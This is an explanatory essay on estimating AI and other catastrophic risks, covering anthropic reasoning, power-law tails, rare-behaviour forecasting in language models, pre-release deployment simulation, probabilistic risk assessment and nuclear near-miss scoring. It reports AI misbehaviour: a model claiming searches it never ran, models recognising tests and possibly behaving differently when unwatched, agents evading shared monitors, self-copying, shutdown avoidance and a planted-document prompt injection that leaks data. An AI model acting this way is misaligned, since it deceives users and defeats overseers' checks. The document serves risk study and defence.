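Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the effect undermines their limits. They modelled how long humans take to become capable of studying their own past, since any species that does so must have survived at least that long. If this step happens by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the effect less than doubles the limits, even when the step normally takes billions of years. This is because survivors of a very dangerous world would usually have developed science early, so their record of survival would be short.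 The correction becomes large only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. They consider that implausible, partly because some African communities showed signs of modern behaviour over 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

### Whether survivors should correct for it

Other critics argue that no correction is needed. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, concludes that estimating risks directly from the record is probably fine, but acknowledges that many capable people disagree. Thomas (2024) defends this view in detail in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that if dangerous eruptions were frequent, survivors would find fewer of them in their past than the true rate would suggest. But he points out that survival is also evidence that such eruptions are rare, and argues that the two effects cancel out.

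The 9% frequency that survivors see in the example above was calculated by assuming that P is 50%, but survivors themselves know only their record and have to estimate P from it. Suppose their record covers 11 periods and shows one eruption, a frequency of 9%. Among planets where people survive all 11 periods, such a record is about four times as common if P is 50% as it is if P is 9%. But people are about 280 times as likely to survive that long if P is 9%. Together, these facts favour 9% over 50% by about 70 to 1, which is exactly the ratio the record would give if eruptions never killed everyone.

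The disagreement is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence, given that they could never have observed anything else. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same history and facts about volcanoes, and differs only in knowing that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that should change Jack's estimate.

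Thomas compares two ways of studying a diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow it, she learns almost nothing from the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack, because she would have found centenarians anyway. If she picks ten young people at random and all of them reach 100, that is good evidence for the diet. People who believe in the anthropic shadow think humanity is like the centenarians. Thomas thinks the comparison is misleading, but he acknowledges that his full analysis depends on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances.

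The dispute matters more for events that nobody could survive than for the limits on natural extinction. Thomas would use Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' original limits without correction, and the corrections that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make are usually small. Alexey Turchin, who accepts the shadow, finds that it does not greatly shorten how long Earth can be expected to stay habitable. He worries instead that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and that unexpectedly small human actions could trigger it.

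### The date of Earth's formation

In 2005, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a way to estimate the frequency of completely sterilising events without counting survival as evidence. Their main example was vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy every planet it reached and prevent new ones from forming. As Thomas sets it out, their method uses when Earth formed, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang.

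If planet-sterilising events were common, most intelligent observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would seldom last long enough to produce them. If two planets form 4 billion years apart and need the same time to evolve intelligent life, and sterilising events happen once every billion years on average, the later planet is only e^(−4), or about 2%, as likely as the earlier one to produce observers. If the events happen once every 10 billion years, the figure is about 67%. Earth's late formation is therefore evidence that the events are rare, even after allowing for the fact that only surviving planets can produce observers.

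Using a model of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom rejected average intervals between catastrophes shorter than 2.5 billion years at the 95% confidence level. Thomas calculates that counting the time without such a catastrophe would give a lower limit of 4.5 billion years at the same confidence level. The two results differ by less than a factor of two, and both imply a yearly risk below one in a billion. Tegmark and Bostrom's method relies on planets having formed at many different times, and nobody has a comparable set of civilisations that developed AI at different dates.

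### From a base rate to an estimate

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to two classes in his collection, intelligent species and known threats. Giving 10% of the weight to intelligent species and 90% to known threats produces a starting probability of about 0.7%, while an equal split produces about 3.3%. Nearly all of either figure comes from the species class, so the choice of weights depends mainly on how closely AI resembles a new intelligent species.

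Evidence about AI itself can then change the estimate. Suppose a worrying discovery is five times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. A forecaster who started at 4% should move to about 17%, and one who started at 0.03% should move to 0.15%. Both have updated equally, but they still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred because they based their starting estimates on different histories.

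The more AI differs from what came before, the less weight a forecaster should give to a base rate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the proposed reference classes altogether. If people can test, repair and withdraw AI as they have earlier technologies, the record of those technologies is a sensible starting point, and only strong evidence should move an estimate far from it. That record is a much weaker guide if AI can pursue goals, copy itself and resist correction, and most of the estimate then has to come from evidence and arguments about AI itself.

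## Extrapolating from small failures to large ones

Analysts can sometimes estimate the probability of an event larger than any yet seen by counting smaller events, measuring how quickly they become rarer as size increases, and extending the pattern.

Extrapolating from small events to large ones works well for asteroids. Suppose, in round numbers, that a rock 10 metres wide reaches Earth once a decade, and that impacts become five times rarer each time the width doubles. Nine doublings give a width of about 5 kilometres and one impact every 20 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used an estimate of one every 6 million years, so the two figures differ by a factor of about three after a 500-fold increase in width. The method works because collisions in space produce fragments of every size, the process changes little over time, and asteroids don't react to defences. Astronomers can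 also check the answer by counting craters on the Moon and large asteroids seen through telescopes.

### Heavy tails

Nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, but some wars and epidemics kill thousands of times as many people as a typical one. A distribution has a heavy tail when very large events, though rare, carry much of the total harm. A common model for such events is the power law

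P(X > x) = (x / m)^(−a),

where X is the size of an event, m is the smallest size counted, and a sets how fast larger events become rarer. If a is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare, which is roughly what Steinhardt found for catastrophes since 1500. If a is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare.

Suppose the death tolls of disasters that kill at least 1,000 people follow a power law with tail exponent a. The chance that one of these disasters kills more than 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, is then about 1 in 900 if a is 0.5 and 1 in 800,000 if a is 1. With one disaster of at least 1,000 deaths a year, the chance that at least one in a century kills more than 800 million is about 11% if a is 0.5 and 1 in 8,000 if a is 1.

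A short record can't distinguish these cases. The standard error of an estimate of a is roughly a divided by the square root of the number of events. With 25 disasters and an estimate of 0.75, the 95% range for a runs from about 0.46 to 1.04, so the chance that a disaster kills over 800 million could be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1.5 million. With 2,500 disasters, the highest and lowest chances would differ by only a factor of about two, but a world that had suffered that many AI disasters would already be in serious trouble.

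### What a clean record rules out

A developer whose tests find no failures can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)^n. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, and smaller for any higher p. Statisticians call 3/n as an upper limit the rule of three. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the same reasoning for human survival, with years in place of trials.

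Suppose a model completes 10,000 test runs without a failure. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. If people then use it a million times a day, the clean record is consistent with anything from no failures to about 300 a day. The developer would need three million clean runs to show, with the same confidence, that the model fails at most once a day, and about 1.1 billion to show that it fails at most once a year. Ordinary testing is therefore a poor way to rule out a failure that must never happen.

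### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

With importance sampling, testers can learn more from the same number of runs by making a rare failure common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model fails only when its input contains a certain word, which appears in one input in a million. A tester can put the word in half the inputs and count each failure as 1/500,000 of a failure.

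In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) extended work on estimating such small probabilities from image recognition to language models. They fed three small models random strings of tokens (words or fragments of words) from eight sources, such as English text and Python code. They looked for tokens that a model would output between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source, then tested how closely several methods could estimate those rates with only 65,536 runs.

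Importance sampling was the most accurate method, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure and may estimate the probability as zero if they are too hard to find. So Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extending it. One version split each internal state into two parts and treated the parts as independent, so that 65,536 samples yielded over four billion artificial combinations. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since developers could easily filter them out, and that the behaviour people worry about involves long sequences of text or action.

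Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a model will respond to it harmfully. A query that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and one that does so once in a billion will both usually look safe in a single test, but their elicitation probabilities show that the first is more dangerous.

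Jones and colleagues based their forecasts on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions, and they assumed the Gumbel family. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores from a test. To these they fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that scored at least as high. They extended the line to forecast the score of the most dangerous query in a much larger set.

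In an idealised case, the most dangerous of 100 queries draws a harmful answer once in 10^8 attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in 10^4. The exponent halves from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries will draw a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 once in 10. A developer could forecast these rates from 1,000 queries without seeing a harmful answer.

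In the main experiment, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of any harmful answer. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. In a separate experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model what role to play) and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own data elsewhere.

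The table gives the average factor by which forecasts missed, calculated on a logarithmic scale. The comparison method fits a log-normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries instead of focusing on the highest ones.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query | 50 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
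| Chance of at least one harmful answer, forecast from 1,000 queries | 19 | 330 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 12,600 |

For the most dangerous query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, as were 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of more than 2,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even forecasts that were wrong by a large factor were usually off by less than two percentage points. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model, and the extreme value method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

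The third row of the table covers a risk that is easy to miss when looking at queries one at a time. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

These results are good evidence that a small test can show the approximate scale of a rare problem. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over increases of up to about a thousandfold, and they think the same line could extend to billions of queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase, and a line fitted to ten points could end up far from the true value. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

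### Later methods and a check against real use

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare behaviour in stages. They generate random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe responses, search for similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth each time, after four stages they reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They multiply conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith does in his chain of premises, but each of theirs is measured.

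The method needs no access to a model's internal workings. Eshra and colleagues applied it to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. They measured extremely long and repetitive answers, which are wasteful but not catastrophic. The estimated probabilities depend heavily on how the prompts are generated, and the researchers say they should not be read as rates in real use.

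Two other papers extend importance sampling and the study of internal activity. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given query by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the change. The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a new method, based on internal activity, for Wu and Hilton's single-token problem in the same range of probabilities.

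OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often new models would misbehave with how often they did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response from each, and had a new model write a replacement. They used the rate of misbehaviour in the replacements as a forecast, then later measured the rate in real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and several GPT-5 models.

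Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

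Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. But they were better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a developer most needs a warning. The simulation can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including.

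### When the pattern breaks

Every method so far assumes that the future will resemble the tests, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when it doesn't. A phrase that triggers a failure might go from appearing in one conversation in a million to one in a hundred the day after someone posts it online, making the failure 10,000 times as common. New tools can also create failures that no earlier conversation could have triggered. Conditions shift even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may account for some of this.

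The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent. If a developer runs 100 tasks 100 times each, and each task has the same result every time, the 10,000 runs amount to only 100 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3% instead of 0.03%.

Correlation is more dangerous after release, because millions of copies of a model can share the same flaw. Suppose a million copies are in use, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing on any day. On average, one copy fails per day, and the damage stays small. Now suppose the copies share a flaw, and each day there is a one-in-a-million chance that something triggers it in all of them at once. The average is still one failure per day, but there is a 99.6% chance of seeing no failures in ten years. The record would then contain no small failures from which to infer the large one.

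Extrapolation also fails if a system behaves differently in tests than in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it always considers the question or changes its behaviour as a result. If a model misbehaved only when it did not think it was being tested, and it recognised 99% of tests, only about 100 of 10,000 clean test runs would be informative. If it recognised every test, the clean runs would put no limit on how often it misbehaved in real use.

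Simulated deployments reduce this problem, since the rate at which GPT-5.2 classified them as tests was much closer to its rate for real conversations. Wu and Hilton suggest a more ambitious approach, in which testers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give a nonzero probability to anything the model might meet after release, and then estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour across that distribution. Methods so far have predicted only single tokens from small models, so they are a long way from doing this.

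Finally, an irreversible catastrophe may differ from earlier failures in more than size, because losing control of AI might involve crossing a threshold, whereas a 10-kilometre asteroid is mainly a bigger version of a 10-metre one. Suppose each copy of a runaway program creates R further copies on average before people delete it. While R is below 1, an outbreak averages 1/(1 − R) copies in total, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. Once R exceeds 1, the outbreak can keep growing until something else stops it. A long record of small outbreaks would show that R had been below 1, but not whether the next model would raise it above 1. A power law fitted to deaths would also leave out a permanent loss of control in which nobody died.

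### Dark speculation

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to estimate harms that have left no record. They want to avoid assuming that nothing worse than the worst event on record can happen, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Their procedure is meant to help people imagine as many of the third kind as possible.

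One team writes a detailed scenario, including who acts, what each step leads to, and where someone could have prevented the disaster. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency combines these figures with estimates for events that have already occurred, publishes the result, and commissions another scenario. The model for this is a US government programme that asks insurers what they would lose in hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta.

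The simplest calculation multiplies the yearly frequency of each scenario by its average loss and adds up the results. Suppose one scenario has a 1 in 100 chance per year and would cost $50 billion, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would cost $10 trillion. Their expected losses are $0.5 billion and $1 billion a year, or $1.5 billion in total. An analyst who relied only on past events would count both as zero. Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who does not use the procedure but might think of each scenario anyway. If the chance of that is 20% for each scenario, the analyst will miss an average of $1.2 billion of the $1.5 billion.

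Having different people write the scenarios and estimate their frequency is meant to prevent exaggeration as well as complacency. A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is, and underwriters who did not write it may find it easier to give it a frequency close to zero. But Carpenter and colleagues note that if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, their estimates could lead a regulator to prohibit or delay a technology without good reason.

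The terrorism example is also easier than the AI case. Insurers know what buildings in Atlanta are worth and how many people work in them, so they can estimate the damage from a bomb even if they have to guess the frequency of bombings. For an AI takeover, both the damage and the frequency would be guesses. The mathematical model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average out to zero, which would not be true if all the underwriters relied on the same mistaken idea. The procedure also doesn't measure how much remains unimagined, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who use it may become overconfident about what they haven't imagined.

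The model also requires the average loss from a catastrophe to be finite. If a is 1 or less, a power law has no finite average unless the analyst sets a maximum loss, and the choice of maximum can then determine the answer. If a is 0.5, for example, raising the maximum a hundredfold raises the average loss about tenfold. For human extinction, the maximum would depend on how much the analyst values humanity's future, which underwriters have no special expertise in judging.

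## Engineering risk analysis and developers' risk reports

Engineers often need to know how likely a disaster is before one has happened. In probabilistic risk assessment, they break the disaster down into smaller failures that do happen, such as a pump that won't start. They measure how often each failure occurs and calculate how often the failures would combine. The nuclear and aerospace industries have used this method for decades. Several groups have recently tried to apply it to AI, where few of the smaller failures have a record of how often they occur.

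### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree traces forward from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A fault tree traces back from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

Suppose a nuclear plant needs electricity to cool its reactor. It loses its outside supply once every five years on average and has three backup generators. The event tree starts with the loss of supply and branches on whether each generator starts. Only the branch on which all three fail ends in a blackout. The fault tree starts with a failed generator and lists the possible causes, such as bad fuel, a dead battery or a flooded basement. When any one cause would produce the failure, engineers add the probabilities, which is a good approximation if they are small. When several things must go wrong together, they multiply conditional probabilities, as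 Carlsmith did with his premises.

If three generators each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But if 5% of each generator's failures have a cause that disables all three at once, such as a flood in the basement they share, the chance of losing all three is at least 1 in 2,000. Engineers call such failures common-cause failures.

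| | Independent failures | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| A given generator fails when needed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| All three fail when needed | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Yearly chance of a blackout | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Yearly chance with a fourth generator in the same basement | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Each generator is as reliable as before, but a blackout is 500 times as likely. Adding a fourth generator in the basement would hardly help, but moving one of the three uphill would help a great deal. The fault tree includes this risk only if somebody thinks of the flood. Even then, the 5% is usually harder to measure than the 1 in 100.

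AI safeguards can share causes of failure too. If three automated monitors each miss 1% of an AI agent's dangerous actions but run on the same language model, they may all miss the same 1%. Unlike a flood, an agent trying to evade the monitors could also search for a weakness they share.

### The nuclear record

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor operates.

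Three major accidents have since melted reactor cores at commercial power stations: Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, where three reactors melted down. With the reactor-years since 1975 rounded, the record looks like this:

| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed frequency | Chance of at least this many at the predicted rate |
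|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

The observed frequency is three to five times the prediction. Bad luck could easily explain the difference on the American count, but almost certainly not on the last count. The 0.4% is calculated as if the three meltdowns at Fukushima were independent, but a single tsunami knocked out the backup power that all three reactors needed. Counting Fukushima as one accident avoids that mistake, but it understates how many reactors a single cause can destroy.

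Analysts also disagree about which reactors belong in the comparison. The Reactor Safety Study examined two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Leaving Chernobyl out makes sense when testing the study's calculations, but not when estimating how often the world's reactors melt down. Some lists add smaller incidents, such as the one at Saint-Laurent in France in 1980, when a little fuel melted. Operators changed their training and equipment after each major accident, so an accident rate that includes older reactor-years may overstate the danger today.

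An error of a factor of five is small compared with the twentyfold gap between the estimates given by two reviewers of Carlsmith's argument about AI. But the nuclear analysts had records of how often pumps and valves failed, and it took decades of reactor operation to show roughly how accurate their estimate was. Even with those records, a 1978 review for the regulator concluded that the study greatly understated its uncertainty.

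### Adapting the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the standard method can't easily be applied to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also discover ways to fail that its designers never considered. The paper compares assessing such a system to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

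Their version therefore gives assessors a structured way to make judgements. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they look for harmful scenarios and trace the steps forward from the system or back from the harm. In one example, an attacker plants a document in the files that an AI assistant consults, the assistant later follows instructions hidden in it, and private data goes to a stranger. Assessors have to consider both harm from an AI that makes mistakes and harm from one that does something dangerous well, which Wisakanto and colleagues expect to be larger.

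For each scenario, assessors choose one of nine likelihood bands. The highest covers probabilities from 1 in 10 to certainty, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. They also choose one of six severity levels, up to "globally catastrophic", based on deaths, economic damage and other harms. A table converts the two choices into a risk level from 0 to 9. The evidence can come from tests, theory, past events or expert judgement, and assessors must record their assumptions. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate in the final result to avoid understating the risk.

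The method ranks dangers, and its overall score is the highest risk level found in any scenario, so the score can't serve as a total probability. If a system had 100 independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the total chance would be nearly 10%, but the system would get the same score as one with only a single such route. The severity scale measures how large a disaster is, not whether humanity could recover from it. The method comes as a spreadsheet, which was still an early test version when Wisakanto and colleagues described it.

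### Risk models for cyberattacks

The non-profit SaferAI has produced more exact numbers for a narrower subject. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. They estimated the yearly loss from each by multiplying four quantities:

- the number of attackers
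- the number of attempts each attacker makes per year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from a successful attempt

For example, 50 gangs that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and $1 million of damage per success, would cause $50 million of damage a year. If AI raised all four quantities by half, the annual damage would be about $253 million, roughly five times as much.

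Murray and colleagues first estimated the losses with little or no use of AI, from case histories, reports on cybercrime and expert review. They then asked how much each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. For the risk model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine human experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and revised them. Each expert made 50 estimates per round for this risk model alone. To cover all nine risk models, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

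The researchers then ran simulations to combine the estimates. Each run took all its numbers from the same expert, which avoids the random mixing of respondents that distorted the essay-contest simulation of Carlsmith's steps. In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected loss. In the other two, AI appeared to reduce it. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the original experts, which excluded rare attacks with very large losses and so lowered the average loss.

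Human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the expected loss would be 37 times smaller. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope that publishing them will help experts find exactly where they disagree.

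In the forum discussion *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic guesses it would be better to describe an AI system in detail and ask experts directly how likely an attacker with access to it is to succeed. A modeller acknowledges that some experts found the test tasks irrelevant to the steps they had to estimate, and says the team is adding more realistic evidence. The critic also says that cyberattacks and loss of control are very different from nuclear accidents, and the modeller agrees about loss of control but is less sure about cyberattacks.

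The risk from cyberattacks is also unusually easy to estimate, because attacks happen constantly and victims can count the money they lose. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also applies SaferAI's method to biological weapons, and concludes that there is too little evidence to set even a minimum figure for the risk. It uses a different approach for the automation of AI research. An estimate of yearly losses in dollars would miss a permanent loss of control that destroyed no property.

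### Pathways without numbers

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps how six kinds of catastrophe might develop, including both sudden and gradual loss of control. For each one, it identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, draws the steps between them as a flowchart, and compares the risk with a historical precedent. For biological weapons, for example, the hazard is an AI model that can help make them, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

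Chin deliberately assigns no probabilities. He designed his flowcharts to show where people could intervene, and they can include dangers for which nobody has useful data. He also distinguishes risks that follow a simple chain from those that involve feedback, in which a small disruption sets off others elsewhere. A plain event tree handles feedback badly because its branches lead only forward.

### What the modellers have not solved

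Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on AI, cybersecurity and risk modelling. One problem they identified is a new form of common-cause failure. Most current risk models treat their estimates as independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack requires both, multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would understate the risk.

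A modeller could estimate these connections, but their number grows quickly, from 10 possible pairs among five quantities to 45 among ten. Each connection needs its own evidence, so a more detailed model may be less reliable than a simple one. Some participants doubted that the available data justified more complexity.

Every model also leaves out scenarios, either because nobody has thought of them or because nobody has time to analyse them, so the total is often best read as a lower bound. A lower bound can still help someone decide which safeguard to build first, but it can't show that a system is safe. SaferAI based its cybersecurity models on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, but there is no equivalent catalogue for loss of control.

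Most models also describe risk at a single moment, although attackers and defenders respond to each other over time. Jackson and colleagues suggest updating a model whenever there is important new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system or an unfamiliar kind of attack, and building several models on different assumptions. The models' estimates of yearly damage might differ widely, but if the same safeguard prevents the most damage in each of them, that may be enough to make a decision.

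Researchers cannot check the totals for catastrophes against outcomes, because there are none. They can still test individual parts of a model, for instance by measuring how much better novice hackers perform with an AI system than without. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the answer most. Simulated experts would make this work cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, because the systems supplying the estimates resemble those being assessed. Future systems might also bias their answers if they recognised that they were estimating the danger of AI.

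### Risk ratings before release

AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and some also publish separate risk reports. Developers often state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic rated the overall risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low" in July 2026, and that of Claude Opus 5.5 as "low" in September.

In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic concluded that the model posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. The company argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and probably couldn't carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. Both claims relied on tests and on staff members' interpretation of the results.

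The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in which a campaigning non-profit grades AI companies, praises Anthropic's tests of whether its models can do AI research by themselves or scheme against their developers, and the effort that goes into drawing out the models' full abilities. But a test can establish only a minimum level of ability because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, testers who fail to get a model to do something haven't shown that it can't. A "low" rating therefore depends on how hard the testers tried and on whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

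"Very low" and "low" have no fixed numerical meaning. One reader might take them to mean 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and another 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100. Both would agree that the rating worsened between July and September, but the first would see a tenfold increase in risk and the second a 10,000-fold increase. The rating could also have worsened partly because the evidence was weaker or the assessors were more cautious, and not only because the model was more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace the qualitative thresholds in its safety framework with quantitative ones tied to risk.

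A rating for one model also doesn't show how small risks add up across models. If the industry released 50 models a year, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 5%. The total would depend on whether each rating covered the model's whole period of use, including the months when only the company's staff could use it.

Developers have a reason to prefer words to numbers, because a precise probability based on weak evidence would look more certain than it is. Wisakanto and colleagues' probability bands are a possible compromise. A company could say that it thinks the risk over a stated period is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and readers could compare that with its previous report or a competitor's.

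Developers write these reports about their own products, so the ratings also need outside scrutiny. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report and broadly agreed with its conclusion, though not with every argument. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's safety framework commits to third-party audits. But it finds that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and don't always make clear who has the authority to decide.

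Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that developers should build the basic risk models, and that outside evaluators should then test and extend them using their own information. The workshop report adds that an organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't later audit that developer. Wisakanto and colleagues observe that a company's own auditors can examine its systems closely but answer to the company, while outside auditors are more independent but often can't see enough. An outsider who sees only what the developer supplies can check whether the evidence supports calling the risk "low", but may not learn of a dangerous ability that the developer's tests missed.

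## Incidents and early warnings

A precursor is a smaller failure that follows part of the same causal path as a larger one. If an irreversible catastrophe has precursors, people can learn something about its probability while they can still prevent it. Nuclear regulators have long used near misses to estimate the probability of worse accidents, and in 2026 AI developers disclosed several failures that might count as precursors.

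### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The 1978 review that criticised the Reactor Safety Study also advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to apply the study's methods to events at real plants. After the Three Mile Island accident a year later, the NRC set up a programme to do so. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the main steps:

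1. A contractor reads the event reports that plant operators have to file, about 100 to 200 a year, and screens out roughly 85% of them.
2. For each remaining event that needs detailed study, an analyst changes a risk model of the plant to match what happened. A pump that failed counts as failed, and other equipment keeps its usual chance of failing.
3. The analyst calculates the probability that these failures would have led to core damage, allowing for repairs the crew could have made.
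4. A second analyst checks the work.

In 1985, the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main feedwater supply, an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve failed to close. The crew recovered and the core was unharmed, but the NRC put the conditional probability of core damage at 1 in 100. The NRC classifies an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

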